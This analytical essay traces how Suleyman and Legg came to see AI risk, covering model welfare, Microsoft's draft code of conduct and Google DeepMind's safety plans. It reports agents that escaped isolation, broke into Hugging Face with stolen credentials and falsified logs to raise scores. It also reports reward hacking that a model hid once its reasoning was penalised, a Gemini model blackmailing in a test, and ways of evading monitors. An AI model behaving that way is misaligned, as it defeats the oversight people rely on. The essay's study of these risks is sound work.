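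But he had not yet changed his mind about extinction. The book is mostly about what people might do with AI. Suleyman accepted that a superintelligence might be impossible to contain, but he called the debate over whether and when it would arrive a "colossal red herring". In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* the same month, he called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. He had said almost the same thing in London eight years earlier. His one exception in the interview was AI that rewrites its own code, which he thought governments might need to license, as they do the handling of anthrax.

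### From tool to "digital species"

Suleyman stopped calling AI just a tool in April 2024, a month after joining Microsoft. In a TED talk in Vancouver, he said that AI developers, including himself, had tended to describe it that way for years, and that the description did not capture what was happening. He said that tools are entirely subject to human control, whereas AI was more dynamic and less predictable. He suggested thinking of AI as a new "digital species", though he asked the audience not to take the phrase too literally. He hoped the comparison would help people decide what to limit.

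Describing AI as a species has its own risk, because a species has interests and people may feel they owe it something. Suleyman argued against that idea in an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI". In its central passage, which the software developer Simon Willison reprinted, Suleyman feared that many people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted developers to build AI that always presents itself as AI and never claims to feel shame or jealousy or to want a life of its own.

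In this argument the danger comes from people's reactions to a machine that talks convincingly, even if it never escapes or disobeys. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* gives some evidence that people were already reacting this way, including an online forum with 16,000 members for people with AI boyfriends, and users' distress when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model. These cases show attachment to chatbots, which is weaker than the desire to give them citizenship that Suleyman predicted.

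Suleyman wrote that "some academics" were beginning to explore model welfare, the idea that developers may owe AI systems some care for the systems' own sake. A critical commentary on LessWrong, *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post*, objected that Anthropic, a leading commercial developer, was exploring it too. Days earlier, Anthropic had given some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations.

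Suleyman's own products make the line he wanted harder to draw. Inflection designed Pi to be a kind and supportive companion, and he went on promising AI companions at Microsoft. His rule is workable, because a chatbot can be kind without claiming that it suffers. But people who confide in a companion every day may come to think of it as a person, whatever it says about itself.

### Humanist superintelligence

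For his first year and a half at Microsoft, Suleyman could not try to build the most advanced kinds of AI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, trace this limit to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft had agreed in that deal not to pursue AGI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, and on 6 November Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead.

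The real reversal came the same day in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where Suleyman (2025) asked how people could contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. By containing he meant securing and controlling the system, and by aligning he meant making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because such a system could keep improving itself, he argued, every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do both constantly and forever. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee safety.

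This demand is hard to meet. If 20 developers each had a 99% chance of containing their systems in any given year, and their failures were independent, there would be about a 13% chance that all 20 would succeed for ten years.

In 2015 Suleyman had not made clear who would limit AI's capabilities, but now he meant everybody. He also accepted the problem at the centre of Legg's Halloween scenario, calling it a collective action problem in which less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He said solving it would take coordination between companies and governments.

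Suleyman's own answer was humanist superintelligence, Microsoft AI's name for very capable AI that is kept limited, controllable and subordinate to people. He wanted systems that specialise in particular fields and have little autonomy. In a shorter version of the argument, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability to keep AI under control. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

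Specialisation could well make AI safer. A system that only diagnoses diseases needs no access to bank accounts or computer networks, and doctors can check its answers against later tests. Suleyman's example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program that solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in ordinary practice would be smaller.

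The example is weaker evidence for specialised AI than it looks. MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, and it got its best result with one of OpenAI's. Its own use is narrow, but whoever controls the underlying models can put them to other uses. Suleyman's other plans are also broad. In the essay he promised everyone a companion to help them learn, work and cope with life, and three months later he forecast that AI would soon do most professional tasks.

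Suleyman also wrote that humanist superintelligence would always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". That is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knew how to guarantee safety. He may have meant that a limited system needs less of this research. But even a limited system needs a working method of keeping it within its limits, and calling it controllable does not provide one.

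In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that had the potential to run away from it. This is closer to a promise than anything he said in 2015, when he only recommended that people slow down if they were afraid. He did not name a test for whether a system had reached that point, so Microsoft would judge its own compliance.

### The code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft set of rules for the models it builds itself and asked the public to comment. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) says that the company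 spent five to six months on it, and lists three requirements:

- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
- It must communicate in ways that people can understand.
- It must treat any breach of the code as a failure.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning.

The third requirement covers AI that breaks rules to finish a job. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks honestly and 90% by cheating, and its developer rewards every completed task, training favours cheating. The developer can score each breach as a failure, but only when somebody notices it. If one breach in four is caught, the cheating agent still scores 67.5%, which is higher than the honest agent's 60%. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on monitoring, which is one reason to forbid models to hide their reasoning.

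Suleyman had once compared AI to washing machines, which cannot resist being switched off. The first requirement, that a model not resist shutdown, makes sense only if a model might resist. Legg's safety work at DeepMind had included the problem of AI resisting shutdown a decade earlier.

The draft is a company document that covers only Microsoft's in-house models. It also came out when restraint was popular. Bishop reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

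### The warning about Claude

Two days after the code came out, Suleyman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of making AI harder to control. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure whether Claude was a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but that the question was "live enough to warrant caution".

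Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argued that this would have disastrous results. His reasoning on control goes roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude on text that says it may be conscious and may deserve moral consideration.
2. A model trained on such text learns to behave as if it had interests of its own.
3. A model that behaves this way will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections.
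4. If it is also more capable than people, they may be unable to control it.

The argument does not depend on Claude being conscious. Even if AI systems are "internally hollow", as Suleyman insists, a machine can act on a belief about its rights without feeling anything. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) likewise presents his objection as one to a choice about training.

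News reports differed on how strong the claim was. EconoTimes used "harder to control", while Constantin (2026) used "impossible" in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. Both have a basis in the essay, where Suleyman wrote that granting AI rights and personhood would make control much harder, and that controlling a superior intelligence that believed it was conscious might be impossible. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his phrase "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

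The best of Suleyman's three objections to Anthropic's approach is that its reasoning is circular. If Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, then Claude's uncertainty is a result of the training and not evidence of an inner life. The same objection applies to Microsoft, because a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any. On this reasoning, no statement by a chatbot should change Suleyman's mind in either direction, and useful evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as research on what consciousness requires.

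His second objection is that Anthropic makes Claude too human by encouraging it to use its own judgement and to approach its existence with curiosity. He pointed out that when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, it held a "retirement interview" and set up a blog for the model's reflections. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that Anthropic would like Claude to be, or at least to see itself as, a free agent, and compares parts of the constitution to a manifesto for AI welfare.

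Suleyman's last objection is that consciousness is very likely biological. He relied on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. Living things must keep their bodies stable to survive, and conscious experience may have evolved to help them do so, whereas a language model has no body to regulate. But Suleyman conceded that the science is unsettled, and "very likely" is weaker than the statement at the start of his essay that AIs are not conscious. A reader who thought there was a 90% chance that consciousness is biological could still agree with Anthropic that the remaining 10% calls for some caution.

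Anthropic had explained its interest in the subject before the dispute. Its *Exploring model welfare* cites a report by the philosopher David Chalmers and other experts. They considered consciousness and a high degree of agency both possible in near-term AI systems, and argued that such systems might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic presented its research as preparation and did not say that Claude was conscious. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* also quotes the company's warning that parts of its thinking may later look "deeply wrong".

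Suleyman also has to account for the rest of Anthropic's constitution, which tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and not to use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction, even when it disagrees. Both companies therefore want a model that lets people shut it down. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands and shares its values will stay safe in situations nobody foresaw, while Suleyman thinks a model with no idea of its own interests will have nothing to defend. Researchers could test his claim by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how they respond to being shut down.

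Some writers on AI safety share his concern but propose a smaller remedy. *Sympathy for the Model, or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic may study AI welfare but objects to putting speculation about it in the constitution. It argues that an AI that wants moral weight for itself is partly selfish, so telling Claude that the matter is open amounts to telling it that it might be selfish and unaligned, and Claude could then learn to be both. This objection is easier to accept than Suleyman's position because Anthropic could meet it by deleting some passages, without agreeing that machine consciousness is very unlikely.

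Other people want Anthropic to go further. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that the company always consult the latest version of Claude Opus about changes to the constitution, and say so publicly if it overrules the model. Anthropic would keep the final decision, but the suggestion still gives some support to Suleyman's prediction that people will want AI systems to have a say in how they are governed.

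The opposite policy is also risky. If a developer penalises a model for every sign of a preference, the model may learn to hide behaviour that its overseers need to see. Microsoft's own rule against hidden reasoning would then be harder to enforce.

Suleyman was still pressing the point at the end of the year in an interview on the *Forward Future* podcast, reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). According to EconoTimes, he said Microsoft would not adopt welfare protections like those Anthropic was considering, and that he would oppose them as long as he held his post.

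### When AI systems got around their limits

Suleyman's main example in the September essay was an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026. About 1,200 AI agents had instructions to get the highest possible score on a benchmark, and each was supposed to be sealed off from the others. By his account, they built a message board inside a store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the open internet and break into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for information that would raise their scores. They also falsified their records to hide what they had done.

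He then asked readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. But the incident itself does not support his case against Anthropic, because in his account the agents broke out in pursuit of a score. Training on welfare might make such behaviour worse, but the example shows that AI systems can behave this way without it.

The incident is much better evidence against what he said in 2015. He had expected people to direct AI and limit what it could do. Here people had done both, but the agents broke the limits while following the directions. One of Kruel's experts had apparently predicted this kind of problem when he compared AI to the sorcerer's apprentice. In the same series, Pat Hayes offered Kruel the comforting idea that a machine without ambitions would leave people alone. The incident weakens that idea too, because a simple instruction was enough to lead the agents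 past their limits.

The false records matter too, because people supervising 1,200 agents have to rely largely on logs, and these agents had edited theirs. A farmer, by contrast, can see at once when a tractor leaves the field. Control that depends on someone noticing a problem becomes less reliable as AI systems act faster and in greater numbers.

### When Suleyman began to worry

According to his later accounts, Suleyman was concerned about AI long before he said so publicly. His 2023 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* suggests the concern began around 2013. If he already feared losing control of AI then, he told his London audience in June 2015 something he did not believe.

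A more charitable explanation is that Suleyman was worried about different dangers. In *The Coming Wave* he recalled a presentation a few years after founding DeepMind in which he warned technology executives about misinformation, cyberweapons, job losses and threats to privacy. These dangers come from people using AI or from its effects on the economy. Someone could worry about all of them in 2013 and still think in 2015 that fear of a runaway machine was a distraction. His 2016 talks on bias and employment fit this reading, and so do his 2023 remarks to *MIT Technology Review*.

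The later accounts are not good evidence that Suleyman foresaw a loss of control by 2013, and the statements he made at the time are a better guide. In the later accounts, he was recalling events ten years afterwards while promoting a book about the dangers of technology, and the word "worried" can cover several different fears.

### Why his answer changed

Suleyman changed his answer partly because of new evidence. In 2015 he had relied on how hard it was to get any input into an AI system. Ten years later, chatbots had learned from much of the internet. In his November 2025 essay, he mentioned models that reason and said AI had passed the Turing test with hardly any acknowledgement. The Hugging Face incident came too late to have caused his reversal, but it gave him a reason to keep his new position.

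But the main argument for worrying did not depend on newer AI systems. In November 2025, Suleyman wrote that he wanted to keep humanity "at the top of the food chain", which is close to Legg's 2008 point about human dominance over other species. Suleyman could have accepted that point in 2015. Progress in AI gave him a good reason to treat the problem as urgent, but it does less to justify his having called it a distraction.

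A second possible explanation is that Suleyman was answering a different question. This fits his statements on consciousness but not those on control. He dismissed machine consciousness and robot rights in 2015 and still does, but he now spends a great deal of time on them because he thinks other people have begun to take them seriously. On control, he made a claim about the future in 2015, when he said that AI "is going to be" a tool under human direction. In 2025 he wrote that nobody knew how to guarantee this.

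His job probably affected the timing. He published his strongest warning about superintelligence on the day he announced that he would build one, soon after Microsoft became free to do so. Microsoft had come late to building its own advanced models, and a reputation for keeping AI under control could set it apart from its competitors. But commercial interest does not explain everything he said. The head of a superintelligence project gains little by admitting that nobody can guarantee its safety. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it sells access to Claude, so his attack on the way Anthropic trains Claude was awkward for Microsoft.

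## Whether safety work keeps pace with building, and Legg's record at Google DeepMind

In 2009 Legg proposed that safety should become the priority once somebody made serious progress towards AGI. He has since led safety research at Google DeepMind, one of the companies closest to building it, and his colleagues there publish long reports on the risks of their models. Google has also kept making those models more capable, in the kind of race Legg warned about. It is hard to tell how much he could have done about that, because his published role is to advise on safety, and a separate body at Google DeepMind approves releases.

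### Legg's roles and authority

Legg led DeepMind's technical AGI safety team for years before he became chief AGI scientist in 2023. He also started an internal community for staff interested in AGI, which by then had about 600 members, or a quarter of the company, according to TIME. Safety researchers were hard to find at first. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the recruit would only do the work part-time for fear of damaging his career. This fits what Legg told Kruel in 2011, that culture was a bigger obstacle than money.

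Legg now leads the company's AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says that the council analyses the risks of AGI and makes "recommendations on safety measures". Legg was one of its four authors, so this description of the council's work is his own as well as the company's. The council works with a second internal group, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, which checks projects against Google's AI principles.

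Neither group has the final decision on a new model. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Legg may sit on the Launch Review forum, and a co-founder can have a lot of informal influence. But his 2009 plan needed somebody with the power to slow the most promising work, and nothing in these descriptions indicates that he has it.

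### Research on human feedback, 2017 to 2018

Legg co-authored three of the better-known safety papers of the late 2010s. In June 2017 he and researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published a method for training AI agents from human preferences. People compared pairs of short video clips and picked the better behaviour, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to act in ways the network scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without a hand-written formula for a good backflip.

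In November 2017 Legg and seven colleagues released a set of small grid puzzles for testing safety. The agent is given one score, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that also counts safe behaviour, such as leaving an off switch alone. Two standard learning agents of the time did badly. A year later Legg helped set out a research programme on reward modelling, in which a model learns what a user wants from the user's feedback and then supplies the reward for training an agent. In this approach, agents trained earlier help people judge work too difficult to judge alone.

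These papers fit the stage of Legg's plan in which the parent organisation develops general ideas about safety while the teams are still looking for a design. The 2017 preference method also became commercially important because OpenAI used it to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Legg's safety research therefore contributed to the product that set off the race among AI companies, although neither he nor his co-authors could easily have foreseen this.

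### The extinction statement and the 70% estimate

In May 2023 Legg and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not commit the signatories to any action. Legg had expressed a similar view to Kruel in 2011, when he ranked AI as the top risk and an engineered pathogen as a close second.

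That September, TIME published Legg's estimate that he and others had a 70% chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028. The problem is how to make powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. Legg thought it might prove easier than people expected and that "in hindsight, it may seem quite obvious". He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not updated their views.

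In 2008 Legg told Yudkowsky that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, but by 2023 he thought a solution by 2028 was more likely than AGI by 2028, which he put at 50%. He changed his view partly because the goal he had in mind was easier. Yudkowsky wanted positive knowledge that a machine was safe before anyone built it, whereas Legg in 2023 was talking about systems that behave as intended. He also had new evidence from language models, which can describe human values in detail, though this is weaker evidence about whether a model will act on those values.

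Even if both estimates are right, they leave a considerable risk. If they are independent, there is a 15% chance that AGI arrives by 2028 and the problem is still unsolved. If they are linked, the chance could be anything from zero to 30%. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls Americans about AI, told TIME that risks as large as those Legg acknowledges justify halting development. Legg's optimism is not an adequate reply, because a 30% chance of missing the deadline is high when the result could be extinction. A better reply would be the argument he had used since 2008, that if one company halted, the others would keep racing.

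### The 2025 safety paper

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its fullest account of how it plans to make AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper deals with "severe harm", meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, with existential risk as the most extreme case. Legg is one of 30 authors and not among the core contributors, so the paper is better evidence of the company's approach than of his personal views.

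Shah and colleagues begin with a dilemma. With most technologies, a company can release a product gradually, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That approach fails when a disaster is irreversible, so developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the danger, and some of their preparations will turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a precedent for precaution, they cite the Manhattan Project scientists, who had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

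They sort the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** A person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to attack a country's infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers it knows to be wrong but that its supervisors will accept.
- **Mistakes:** The system does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance.
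- **Structural risks:** Harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to any one of them would have prevented it.

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should deal with most mistakes and that structural risks need new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply. That scope leaves out much of what worried Legg in 2009, because the danger in the Halloween scenario comes from many groups working at once.

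Four assumptions about the pace of progress shape the plan, and they can be set beside what Legg had said years earlier.

| Assumption in 2025 | What the authors conclude from it | Legg's early view |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human level. | People cannot supervise such systems alone, so AI must help. | The brain is not the most intelligent machine possible. |
| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. | Developers need methods they can add quickly to current training. | Human-level AI had a 50% chance by 2028. |
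| AI that does research could speed up its own development. | AI may have to do more of the safety work, because people would have little time to react. | Self-improvement could be very fast or impossible. |
| Capabilities will not leap far ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. | Researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and correct them for the next. | A group could move its design to a computer a thousand times faster. |

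The last assumption matters most. If it is wrong, a method that works on one model may fail on the next without warning. The assumption also applies only when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. The jump from a desktop to a supercomputer in Legg's scenario would not be gradual, so the plan depends on companies scaling up gradually even when a rival seems about to make a large jump.

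Shah and colleagues prefer experiments to proofs because approaches that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. Legg made much the same point to Yudkowsky 17 years earlier. Shah and colleagues still think long-term theoretical work is worth funding.

To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, limit some functions to approved users and protect the model from theft. Testers then try to get past the defences.

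Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. They first try to train a model with the right goals, which requires them to recognise good behaviour even when they could not have produced it themselves. Dragan and colleagues give the example of a winning move by AlphaGo that Go experts failed to appreciate when they saw it. One remedy is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. In case the training fails, developers also treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They limit what it can access and have other AI systems watch it, with monitors that use little computing power passing suspicious cases to more capable ones. Shah and colleagues warn that the monitors could be misaligned too, and might then choose not to report what they see.

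The company intends to collect such evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. In 2025 the simplest argument was that current models could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but its researchers expected that this argument might soon stop applying. They were far from being able to certify a model by understanding how it works inside, and they called the whole approach "a roadmap rather than a solution".

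Legg was equally modest about the paper in an interview quoted in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). He said there was no simple recipe for safety, but that something could be done. He also said AGI would be a very powerful technology that "can and should be regulated".

### Gemini 4 Argon and the unmentioned shortcuts

Google had a chance to apply these ideas to a much stronger model in 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September for programming, office work and defence against cyberattacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the safety findings that the company published two weeks later. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

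The full document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has a long chapter on loss of control. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved. By Google's assessment, the self-accelerating research that the 2025 authors considered plausible had not begun.

The most useful result for Legg's question came from an accident. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating, which they call reward hacking: getting a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

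- Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure tracks the number of cheats, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Somebody who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though total cheating had risen and hidden cheating had roughly quadrupled.

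In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, and other models may respond differently. Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour, so Google's safety researchers had understood the danger, but the company made the mistake anyway. It then published the result, which other developers can use, as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

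Legg told Patel in 2023 that a safe AI should understand the world and human ethics and reason carefully about what to do, so that people could check how it reached a decision. He returned to this idea in his December 2025 interview with Hannah Fry. He calls it "system 2 safety", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. The idea works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and in the accidental run it did so less and less.

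Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan defended readable reasoning in one of the DeepMind Institute's opening essays in September 2026. They criticised a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网, and argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix such problems, so regulators had a role. They thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent, so they did not call for a halt.

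Google also has a weakness here. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model get past a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for this ability existed yet. On the test, Gemini models generally show more of this control than OpenAI's. Strong control makes a clean-looking reasoning record less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that a model is hiding anything.

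### Is there a practical theory of safe AI?

The last point on Legg's Halloween slide was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI in the early 2020s. He was right, and there is still no such theory at the end of 2026. Developers have methods that often work, but they can't reliably predict when those methods will fail.

One example comes from Google DeepMind's own interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. Developers often train a model to imitate answers written by an older one, the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting the teacher's bad answers is often surprisingly ineffective at keeping the new model from learning the behaviour they show. They studied a Gemini model that resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For one small set of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers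 with another model's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers considered seven explanations and still did not know which features of the data passed the behaviour on.

Other researchers are only starting to quantify the causes. On 3 December 2026 a group from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), discussion of the subject still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. A working theory would let engineers calculate in advance how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour.

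Legg's "chicken and egg" answer to Kruel now looks half right. He doubted that abstract analysis would get far before researchers had real systems to study, and both of these studies depend on models that did not exist in 2011. But having those systems has not quickly produced a theory, and researchers must explain new behaviour in each generation. That does not yet refute the 70% estimate, since 2028 is more than a year away and Legg might count a set of reliable methods as a solution. In 2023 he also told TIME that developers might need "more interesting alignment techniques" one or two generations after the first Gemini. Argon belongs to the fourth generation, so by his estimate developers may already need such techniques.

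### Did safety become the focus?

Google argues that its safety work has grown along with the technology. The company introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks, in May 2024. It had revised the framework twice by September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework sets thresholds of dangerous ability in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the manipulation of users. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory. For Gemini 3, Google says it ran its most comprehensive safety tests so far, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and published its risk assessment with the launch.

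Critics can point to the earlier release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released an experimental version to the public in March 2025 but published a short safety document only about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment to openness about safety that it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It did better with Gemini 3, which suggests that outside pressure helped or that its procedures had improved.

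Legg's plan required safety to become the focus once progress was serious, but neither side's evidence shows that it did. By Google's own account, progress is now serious. In their opening essay for the institute, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected "those gaps to be closed soon", as Constantin reports. They also named loss of control over self-improving systems as a future danger. Yet two weeks later Google launched Argon as a product for programmers and businesses.

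A company can do more safety work every year without making safety its focus, if its other work grows as fast or faster. To judge whether this is true of Google, outsiders would need to know how it divides its researchers and computing power between the two, but its safety reports mostly describe procedures and tests. On the public evidence, safety has become a required part of building models at Google, but making them more capable is still the main aim.

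### The arms race

The arms race that Legg had feared in 2011 came, but it was public and began mainly for commercial reasons, not from a secret panic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. In February 2023 the company announced a rival chatbot, and in April it merged its two AI laboratories. Hinton and Bengio, the best-known converts to Legg's view of the timing, changed their minds the same year, so alarm grew alongside competition and probably did not start the race.

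Governments competed openly too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios reported that the wish to beat other countries had largely replaced official concern about existential risk. Legg had expected fear of the technology to drive such a contest, but the message in Paris was closer to impatience with people who feared it.

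Google contributed to the competition to build advanced AI. Its researchers invented the transformer, and its purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic. Legg's own reason for starting DeepMind was that somebody would build the technology anyway and a careful team should be in front. DeepMind was early to act on this reasoning, but others could easily adopt it, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each had a version of it.

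Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that one careless developer can make everyone else's restraint ineffective, and they call for shared standards to avoid a "race to the bottom". This is a reasonable argument for regulation but a weaker one for a company's own speed, because every competitor can use it. Manyika said that the only race Google wanted to join was the one to get the technology right, according to 凤凰网. Meanwhile, Alphabet told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year, about twice as much as in 2025.

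### Legg's own conduct

Legg has spoken publicly about the danger even while working at Google DeepMind. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of Legg's co-authors on the 2017 preference paper, had just proposed that companies slow their releases of the most advanced models without pausing development. Constantin reports that Legg called the idea "worth considering" but said people still had to discuss how to do it. His opinion did not bind Google. Slower releases would give only partial protection, because a company could keep building and using stronger models internally, and the Halloween scenario takes place before anything reaches the public.

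He has also widened his work beyond safety. Early in 2026 he advertised for a senior economist to report to him and lead a small team studying the economy after AGI. One of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates 11 policies for dealing with economic disruption, according to the institute's website. Legg wrote in his thesis that intelligent machines could bring unprecedented wealth, but he did not discuss who would receive it. The new work fills that gap, and it makes sense for someone who gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, though it does not make a misaligned machine any safer.

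Legg did not promise in 2009 to stop or slow a project, so Google's decision to keep building does not break his word. He did most of what his plan called for an individual to do: he joined a leading project, recruited safety researchers when few people wanted the job, and helped develop methods that the whole industry now uses. The fairest criticism is that he helped found a company on the expectation that a careful leader could make the first AGI safer, and then accepted a position in which he can only recommend caution. The clearest test of his influence would be how Google responded if the council recommended delaying a model, but the council gives its advice in private.

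## Weapons and outside oversight

Attempts to control what DeepMind does with AI began before the councils that now advise Google DeepMind existed. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use, and Suleyman later promoted several other ways for outsiders to examine AI companies. Few of these gave anyone the power to stop a project. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose. By then Suleyman worked for Microsoft, which had sold technology to armed forces for decades.

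### The terms of the 2014 sale

The public learned about the ethics board from the press. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*, the technology news site The Information reported that Google was setting up the board as part of the deal, to make sure the company did not abuse DeepMind's technology. Google gave no details, so people speculated about it. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in one month, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the American military.

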